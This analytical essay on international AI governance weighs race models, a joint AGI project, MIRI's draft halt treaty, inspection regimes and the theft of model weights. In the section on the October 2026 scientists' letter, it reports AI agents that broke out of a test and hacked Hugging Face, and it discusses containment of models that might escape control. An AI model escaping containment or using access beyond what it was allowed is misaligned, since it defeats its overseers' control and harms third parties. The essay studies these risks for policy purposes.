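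A common ceiling keeps the members level with each other, and mutual inspection lets them confirm this. If the agreement broke down, they would start racing again as close and well-informed rivals, which is the worst case in this model. The result is less worrying while the agreement holds, because the model assumes that every team chooses its safety level in secret, whereas inspectors could check that choice. The model also assumes a single race with a single prize, which fits a sudden leap to superintelligence better than years of gradual improvement.

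Advocates of an American race to superintelligence believe that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues from these assumptions that a race would be extremely dangerous even for the winner. A rival might attack before the system was finished, the developer might lose control of it, or the few people in charge of it might become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

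They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which a state cheats only if it expects the other to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state is better off cheating even when the other keeps its word. In the payoff example, the trust dilemma turned into a prisoner's dilemma when the models became more valuable and the penalty stayed the same.

In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which doesn't fit the argument in the text.) A state should therefore hold back if it sees at least a one in nine chance that the other will too, so inspection could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

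That reassuring figure assumes that a country racing alone gains very little. This is more plausible under an agreement not to build superintelligence than in a project halfway to building it, because a country that leaves the project takes an advanced system with it. Katzke and Futerman also expect inspection to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI and the economy would not yet depend on it. But once a joint project served every member's banks and hospitals, its inspectors would see much more that governments want to keep private.

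*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, allows the two states to be unequal. In its model, each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad a catastrophe would be and how certain the states are that superintelligence is possible. The states may both pause, both race or face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

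In the model by Roussel and colleagues, as in the one by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger of a race is greatest when the two states are nearly level. But the case in which the state that is behind races matters more inside a joint project, because it suggests that a member that is behind and not very worried about catastrophe is a likely candidate to break away. The Roussel model has only two states and no inspectors or penalties, so it cannot show how well an agreement would restrain such a member.

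### A rival outside the project

If China stays out, the members also race against China. Pooling their chips should give them a bigger lead, but China might respond by centralising its own AI work. Forethought adds that the American government might find it politically harder to pause a project that it had presented to voters as a way to beat China. Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would intensify the race, but it bases this on qualitative reasoning about the size of the lead and calls the overall effect very unclear.

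The race could also turn into a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate to war. Katzke and Futerman reason that a state could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, didn't know about the project, or thought they could still win. A more successful coalition would make China less likely to believe that it can win.

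A rival outside the project also strengthens every member considering leaving. Forethought lists threats that allies could use to get the United States to negotiate, including supplying China with chipmaking equipment and even selling it model weights. Allies could repeat those threats after joining. In the payoff example, a Chinese offer to a small founder would raise the value of leaving above what that founder could achieve with its own chips. Admitting China would remove the buyer, but the other members would then have to worry about China leaving.

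### Equal steps and inspection

Plan A addresses racing among members by raising the ceiling for everyone at the same time and rate. This removes the most obvious grievance, but members still benefit unequally. A country with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of each new model, so it has more reason to want the next increase, and its partner has more reason to delay. The parties could partly offset this difference by sharing computing power or income when the ceiling rises.

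Inspection can catch a national programme early, but a member may have good reasons to refuse it. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control treaties are rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance without seeing enough to threaten a state's security. Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests another reason to limit what inspectors reveal. They would do better to report whether a national programme breaks the rules than how good its models are.

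The project also needs internal oversight. For a national AGI project, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe separately from the people who manage it. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends response plans for stolen weights, a rival's AGI and an internal power grab. A joint project should add a plan for a member's departure, agreed before anyone has a particular member in mind.

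Some treaty designs, including A Narrow Path's twenty-year ban on superintelligence, rely on independent national regulators to do much of the inspecting. Critics who study Chinese politics doubt this would work in China, where regulators answer to the party and nominal independence gives them little protection when national priorities change.

Even if Beijing wanted to comply, it might not find out what its provinces were doing. Local officials gain from growth and prestige and tend to protect successful companies. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution and switched off monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. An AI company with friends in a provincial government might get similar help. It could train several models below the legal limit and combine them afterwards, while local inspectors saw only the paperwork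 for each.

The critics suggest asking for competence and outside checks instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry offers a precedent, since inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work there alongside Chinese regulators who answer to the government. For AI, central inspection teams could bypass local officials, as they did in the clean-air campaign. That would deal with a disobedient province, but not with a central government that had decided to cheat.

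### Penalties and shutdown powers

The simplest penalty for leaving is to take away the departing member's share of the profits. Forethought's draft has no rules for leaving, so the members would have to add this one. If the project earned $10 trillion a year, an average founder other than the United States would give up about $190 billion, which is a strong reason for a small country to stay. The American share would be $5.2 trillion, but if the United States left, the project might not earn enough to pay anyone.

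The other founders could not easily punish the United States. Under the Forethought draft, enforcement requires two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any penalty against itself with its majority. The formal rules therefore constrain the eight smaller founders much more than the United States, which is the country most able to leave. The smaller founders' real leverage would be outside the voting system, mainly in the chip supply chain.

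Such leverage can also fade. China now depends on foreign chips, but it will have less to lose from breaking an agreement once it can make enough good ones itself. In the payoff example, L shrinks while v grows. A treaty that is stable in 2028 could be unstable in 2035 even if no one's intentions change. The critics would therefore offer China lasting benefits from the start, such as access to the safest advanced models and senior roles in joint research.

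Forethought concedes that the American government might reject the founders' kill switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If ownership followed the founders' shares, the eight founders other than the United States would own about 22 per cent of the founders' chips. If they destroyed them all, the United States would still have the other 78 per cent, so the loss would hurt it but probably not stop it.

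The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal from 2026, gives members much stronger powers. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power at a few closely watched sites and develop AI there. A minority of the members, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch the machines off remotely, so that no majority could protect a dangerous project. A large enough minority could also vote for a pause. As a last resort, any country with suitable missiles could destroy the sites, which would stand far from cities to limit deaths.

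The 30 per cent rule is better than giving every member its own switch. Suppose each of nine members has a 5 per cent chance in any year of wanting to stop the project for reasons of its own, such as an election or a trade dispute. If one member can stop it, the chance of a shutdown is 37 per cent a year. If three must agree, the chance falls below 1 per cent, as long as they decide independently. But allies often don't, and a bloc of three could act as one country would. The missiles also undo part of the benefit, because they let a few powerful members stop the project alone.

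### Deadlock and brinkmanship

If each member can block the next step, the project can deadlock, and its moving ceiling then becomes a fixed one. If each of nine founders independently has a 90 per cent chance of approving a step, all nine will approve it 39 per cent of the time, while at least six will approve it 99 per cent of the time.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) deals with deadlock by giving other countries a say in only a few decisions and leaving the United States to run the project day to day. This would make the project faster and more acceptable in Washington. But a member that is usually outvoted may look for influence elsewhere, including through its own programme.

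The power to destroy what others have built leads more naturally to brinkmanship, where each side threatens a disaster that neither wants. This is a central objection to Plan A as a bargain. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the United States and China would each put their economy at the mercy of the other's switch without first agreeing how to settle disputes, and asks whether the plan is to have regular Cuban Missile Crises. A good agreement narrows what the parties can fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute rules are supposed to do. But in Plan A's scenario, countries ban a practice when most of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", think it unsafe.

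In the discussion below the essay, its author adds that a government might use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain from a mutual shutdown. Chinese leaders might also fear that an unstable American president would trigger one. In nuclear deterrence, radar can detect a missile launch, but warnings of dangerous AI would come from experts who disagree, so each side would find it harder to tell a sincere shutdown from an attack.

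A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He also thought that openness and mutual vulnerability, even without further rules, would be a large improvement on the present. That may be true once the deal is in force, but part of the objection is that governments would not sign it in this form. The critic doubts that a better procedure would be easy to find, because a tie-breaking rule that suited the United States would probably not suit China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

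Another objection is that China may see no need for the deal. The essay puts the American lead at about eight months and lists industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. A government that doesn't expect to lose might not accept such intrusive inspection. The AI Futures Project replied that whoever is behind will want a deal more, so if China catches up, the United States will have more reason to seek one. But at exact parity, neither side would have that reason, and according to the race models, a failed agreement would be most dangerous then.

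Supporters of multi-sovereign deterrence expect states to escalate in steps, from trade restrictions through cyberattacks and sabotage to missiles, with several chances to stop along the way. The states would announce their thresholds in advance but keep them vague, so that no government would have to attack merely to keep its word. But vague thresholds are easier to cross by mistake. The strategy's author is unsure whether it would do more good than harm.

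Temporary halts would be safer to use than destruction, because a mistaken halt would cause a few months' delay rather than the loss of a data centre. But a member that secretly held a copy of the weights could abuse halts to slow the rate at which its copy fell behind. At the growth rates in the earlier example, one three-month halt every year would halve that rate.

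## The case for a halt or for inspection without joint development

Critics of joint development usually prefer one of two simpler arrangements. Governments could halt frontier AI development, or they could leave it to companies and send international inspectors to check on them.

### What MIRI would stop

The most detailed plan for a halt is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI published it in November 2025 and briefly covered its fifteen articles in a *Summary* in May 2026.

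Under the draft, anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must open their code and data to review, use only approved methods and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical software and self-driving cars. MIRI chose the 10²⁴ limit because it doesn't expect models trained below that level with 2025 methods to be dangerous, and because the limit leaves some room for better methods. Some near-frontier models of August 2025 had used somewhat more, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

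Governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites that inspectors can enter. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

A technical body would test lawfully trained models and propose new thresholds if the models turned out more capable than expected. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold immediately for thirty days. Keeping the change longer would require approval from the governing council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

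The draft also bans research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread a training run over scattered machines. MIRI admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but bases its case for doing so on an older estimate that training methods become three times as efficient each year. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so 16 H100s equal roughly 50 to 160 home computers. After about four years of threefold gains, a single home computer could do the same work, and no inspector could keep track of all the home computers.

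### Existing models and stolen copies

MIRI would let people keep using the models they already have. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released the weights of many of them online. MIRI accepts that nobody can stop people from running the released models. It would only forbid more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that predates the agreement.

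None of the fifteen articles deals with stolen weights. The closest is a recommendation, in an appendix on what governments can do today, that AI projects have better security to keep models from terrorists and rogue states. A stolen copy would be in much the same position as a downloaded one, except that inspectors would not know who had it.

A halt has a clear advantage over every design that lets the frontier rise, because lawful developers would produce no better model to steal. MIRI doesn't mention this. Suppose a spy stays inside a laboratory for five years. With the growth rates used earlier, a frontier that rises fourfold a year would give the spy a model with about 1,000 times the effective compute of the first one they copied. Under a halt, the spy could only improve the first copy. If the research ban held that improvement to 0.1 powers of ten a year, the result would have about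 three times the original's effective compute.

The weights should also get easier to protect. Security engineers would guard the same few files year after year instead of a new and more valuable one every few months. Fewer employees would need access to the weights once nobody was developing successors. But the files would still have to be in every data centre that serves customers, so the number of places to break into would stay about the same.

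The obvious objection to a halt, as to any fixed cap, is that an old stolen copy keeps its rank for as long as the halt lasts, which MIRI thinks could be decades. Even if the thief progressed by only 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, they would be ten times ahead after a decade.

How far ahead the thief gets depends mostly on how many chips it has hidden. If the stolen model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, its lawful owner is allowed to add at most a thousandth of that. MIRI thinks smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The table applies MIRI's figure for the speed of an H100 to clusters of different sizes.

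| Hidden H100s in one cluster | Time to add another 10²⁶ FLOP | Can investigators find it, according to MIRI? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 days | Easily |
| 10,000 | 4 months | Probably |
| 1,000 | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 32 years | Perhaps not |

If MIRI is right about what investigators can find, a thief would have only clusters too small to improve a frontier model quickly by computation alone. That is a strong argument for a halt, but a weaker one if the thief can link many small clusters, which is why MIRI wants to ban research into doing so.

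Inspectors are much less likely to find the stolen file itself. The draft gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. Inspectors may search vehicles that leave in the meantime, which makes it hard to remove a thousand chips, but someone could delete the file in that time and keep another copy elsewhere. The whole council must also agree to each of these inspections, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. MIRI expects both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well. The most likely source of news about a stolen model is probably somebody who has worked with it, and the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

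The technical body could become a new target for theft, because it may ask for copies of models trained above the lower threshold, including the finished ones. Most of these would be well behind the best existing models, so a thief would gain little from them. Under one article, countries will not get access to models they did not train, but another requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. A final text should exclude weights from the second rule.

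A stricter halt would deal with stolen copies better. If governments destroyed the existing chips and closed the factories that make them, a thief would have little to run the model on. MIRI estimates that a country might then need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. MIRI decides against the idea because people would lose the use of today's AI and because it thinks inspectors can track the chips. Someone worried chiefly about theft might still favor the stricter halt.

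The value of a halt also depends on when it starts. MIRI wrote in 2025 that existing models didn't clearly seem capable of contributing much to building superintelligence. It warned that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must control how people use AI as well as how they train it, and use is much harder to check. The models that got through AISI's hardened network were released after MIRI wrote this. A halt today would leave those models in use, along with any copies spies have already made.

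A halt also has to cover every country. MIRI estimates that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up, but a developer in a third country could skip that wait by stealing a model.

### Should an international project be exempt?

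MAGIC's supporters would ban everyone except one international consortium from training AI above a certain threshold. Opponents of the exemption argue that the threshold exists because nobody knows how to build more capable AI safely, and that if this is true, the same model would escape control in the same way whether a company, an army or an international body built it. MIRI agrees, and says explicitly that regulators and international bodies don't know how to align advanced AI either.

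An exemption for the consortium is hard to justify wherever governments draw the line. If the line is low enough that crossing it is harmless, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects and will ask why only the consortium may. If it is so high that crossing it might be disastrous, the consortium shouldn't cross it either. Opponents also think a ban without exceptions would be easier to defend in public. People can more readily accept that nobody may build something, even to cure cancer, than that a more responsible group may build it for them.

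MAGIC answers that the danger depends on how a developer trains a model as well as on its size. The consortium could stop a training run if something looked wrong, whereas a company in a race would risk falling behind if it waited. Plan A's supporters reason similarly about a shared ceiling, and they also count on AI models to do much of the safety research.

To illustrate how much this answer achieves, suppose the frontier advances in ten steps, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of disaster if a company hurries and 1 per cent if it is careful.

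| Who takes the ten steps | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Five companies, in a hurry | 64% |
| Five companies, carefully | 39% |
| One project, in a hurry | 18% |
| One project, carefully | 10% |
| Nobody | 0% |

In this example, having one developer reduces the risk more than being careful does. The reply therefore works better for MAGIC than for Plan A, which keeps separate companies. In practice, though, those companies could learn from one another's near misses, and their risks would overlap. But opponents of an exemption compare the consortium with a halt, not with a race, and MIRI regards even a 10 per cent chance of extinction as unacceptable. The last row also makes a halt look safer than it would be, because some covert project may take the steps anyway.

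Gradual steps help only if the developer can tell beforehand which steps are dangerous. MIRI argues that nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain dangerous abilities, and that the hardest problems may appear only when it is too late to recover. It is just as sceptical about leaving safety research to AI, because early models may not be good enough at it, better ones are more dangerous to build, and either way people would have to trust the work of systems they don't yet know how to align. Plan A tries to address this concern by pausing at the level of the best human experts, but that is a guess about where the danger begins, and MIRI would stop well before that level.

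The risk of theft weakens the case for exempting a consortium from a halt. Governments would exempt the consortium because it is careful, but a thief who copied its model could train it further without those precautions. The exemption's safety therefore depends on how well the consortium protects its weights. If development halted at a lower level of capability, a thief would get a less capable model.

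MIRI leaves open the possibility of joint development later. Its possible conditions for ending the halt include a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, strong controls on misuse and the spread of models, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. The disagreement with MAGIC is therefore partly about whether the safety research or the project should come first.

A joint laboratory could also do safety research under the same limit on training compute as everyone else. An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, proposes a "CERN for AI Safety" alongside compute limits that fall as methods improve. If such a laboratory stayed below the limit, a thief could steal useful research from it but no better model than elsewhere.

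### Inspectors instead of builders

Some people who want strict international rules regard a "CERN for AI" as a distraction. In their view, politicians might fund one more laboratory, two or three generations behind the leaders, but it would do little for safety. They think it would help if all the leading companies stopped and merged into one project, but that the companies would never accept this. They believe the world is short of enforcement rather than research, so they want governments to agree now on a few things that no developer may do, and then set up an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

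This argument is politically persuasive, since creating a new agency is easier than merging OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the nuclear precedent does not quite fit the proposed order. Countries agreed on the IAEA's statute in 1956, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose rules IAEA inspectors check, took effect only in 1970. The inspectorate came first, which suggests that governments can start building one for AI before they agree on which uses to forbid.

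The IAEA also shows how large such an agency can become. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals on equipment and material. A seal works because anyone taking the material has to break it. Model weights need a different kind of check because a thief can copy them without removing anything.

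AI inspectors could still do a lot about theft. They could test whether a company's security is as good as it claims, search its logs for intruders and order it to fix any problems they found. Outsiders now rely mostly on what companies admit or what unnamed sources tell reporters. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes an international body that brings together national AI safety authorities, and suggests that countries could make access to their markets conditional on meeting common standards. If those standards required companies to protect model weights well, a company that failed to do so would lose customers.

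Inspection doesn't determine how fast frontier models improve. If governments set no limit on capabilities, companies keep racing, so a stolen copy becomes outdated faster than under any of the joint designs, but the next model is also ready to steal sooner. If governments forbid certain capabilities, companies race to that limit and stop. Once they reach this fixed cap, stolen copies don't fall any further behind.

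Acheson and Lilienthal's consultants thought inspection alone would fail because inspectors could not tell what the owner of a lawful plant meant to do with it. This objection is weaker for AI training. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could tell the two apart, or fit slower cables that make large training runs impractical. It is much harder to judge what a finished model is doing, so inspectors are worst at recognising the work of a thief who only wants to run a stolen model, for example to break into computers.

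### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, 463 scientists in 34 countries published an open letter calling for an international body. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. That summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that makes tools for AI developers. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed similar cases.

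dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* gives the letter's three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, use or test models capable of hacking should adopt strong containment at once, and at first keep the models physically disconnected from outside networks.
- An international body should set standards for safer ways to give such models internet access, and keep a record of containment failures.
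- Developers must report every security incident that involves a containment failure to this body, which would eventually make it public.

David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said the scientists drafted it after talking with people in both AI and computer security (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The letter doesn't blame the incidents on AI alone, and describes some of them as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

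Yann LeCun, a prominent researcher who didn't sign, holds a similar view. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, he has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks. But engineering failures are still a good reason to have common standards and a register of accidents. A stronger objection is that existing law may be enough. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said shortly before the letter appeared that the bloc's AI Act could deal with rogue AI. However, the act doesn't bind companies everywhere, and the safety accord that six American companies had signed at the White House that September was voluntary.

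The signatories were worried about models escaping, but many of the same precautions would also protect against theft. A remote hacker would have trouble copying a model on a disconnected network, at least until its developer reconnects it to serve customers. The signatories didn't ask for a capability limit or a joint laboratory, so companies would keep building better models at their own pace.

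The register could be the most useful part against theft. Companies and governments have reasons to hide thefts, as the Netherlands did after A. Q. Khan left. If they had a duty to report them, other developers would learn which defences had failed. The letter proposes reports of containment failures, so governments would have to extend the duty to break-ins from outside. They would also have to delay publication until other companies had fixed the same weakness.

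Canada may provide a way to start. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, has talked with his counterparts in the G7, a group of seven large democracies, about a "technology stability board". Riehl writes that the board would regulate how companies test, evaluate and release models, and include a system for reporting incidents. China isn't a member of the G7, so a board limited to that group couldn't monitor the laboratories where a stolen American model might end up.

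### Comparing the four arrangements

| | Old stolen copies | New weights worth stealing | Number of targets | Reliance on members' restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stay level with the best lawful models, and pass them if the thief improves them | None from lawful developers | All sites that run the best existing models | High, and perhaps for decades |
| Inspection alone, no ceiling | Become outdated at the pace of the market | Many, and soon | Every leading company | Low, since nobody has to slow down, but governments must admit inspectors |
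| Joint project | Fall behind the project, but perhaps not behind what others may build | Few, but the best in the world | One site or several | High, because a member could leave with the weights or seize them |
| Moving ceiling | Fall behind while the ceiling rises, catch up whenever it stops | Better ones after every step | Every licensed company | High, with a new decision at each step |

No arrangement does well in both of the first two columns, because the new models that make a stolen copy outdated are also the next targets for theft. Which column matters more depends on the thief. A halt works better against a state that can break in repeatedly, since the state would soon steal each new model built under the other arrangements. If the thief is a criminal group that got lucky once, a halt only keeps its copy among the most capable models for longer.

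The last column counts against a halt more than supporters of a halt tend to admit. Governments would have to keep enormous numbers of chips from being used for what they do best, for longer than most arms control agreements have lasted. MIRI's draft requires a country that leaves to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, but a country that wanted to cheat would do neither. But compliance is easier to judge under a halt than under a moving ceiling, because a large general-purpose training run is a violation whatever the developer's reasons. The parties also don't have to negotiate a new limit every year or two.

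All the other arrangements include inspection, so governments could start with it before choosing among them. MIRI itself describes a gradual path in which the United States and China first track chips, share information and give notice of large training runs, and only later agree to binding limits. Frontier models would keep improving in the meantime. Any model that a spy copied just before the halt would then match the best lawful models until the halt ended.
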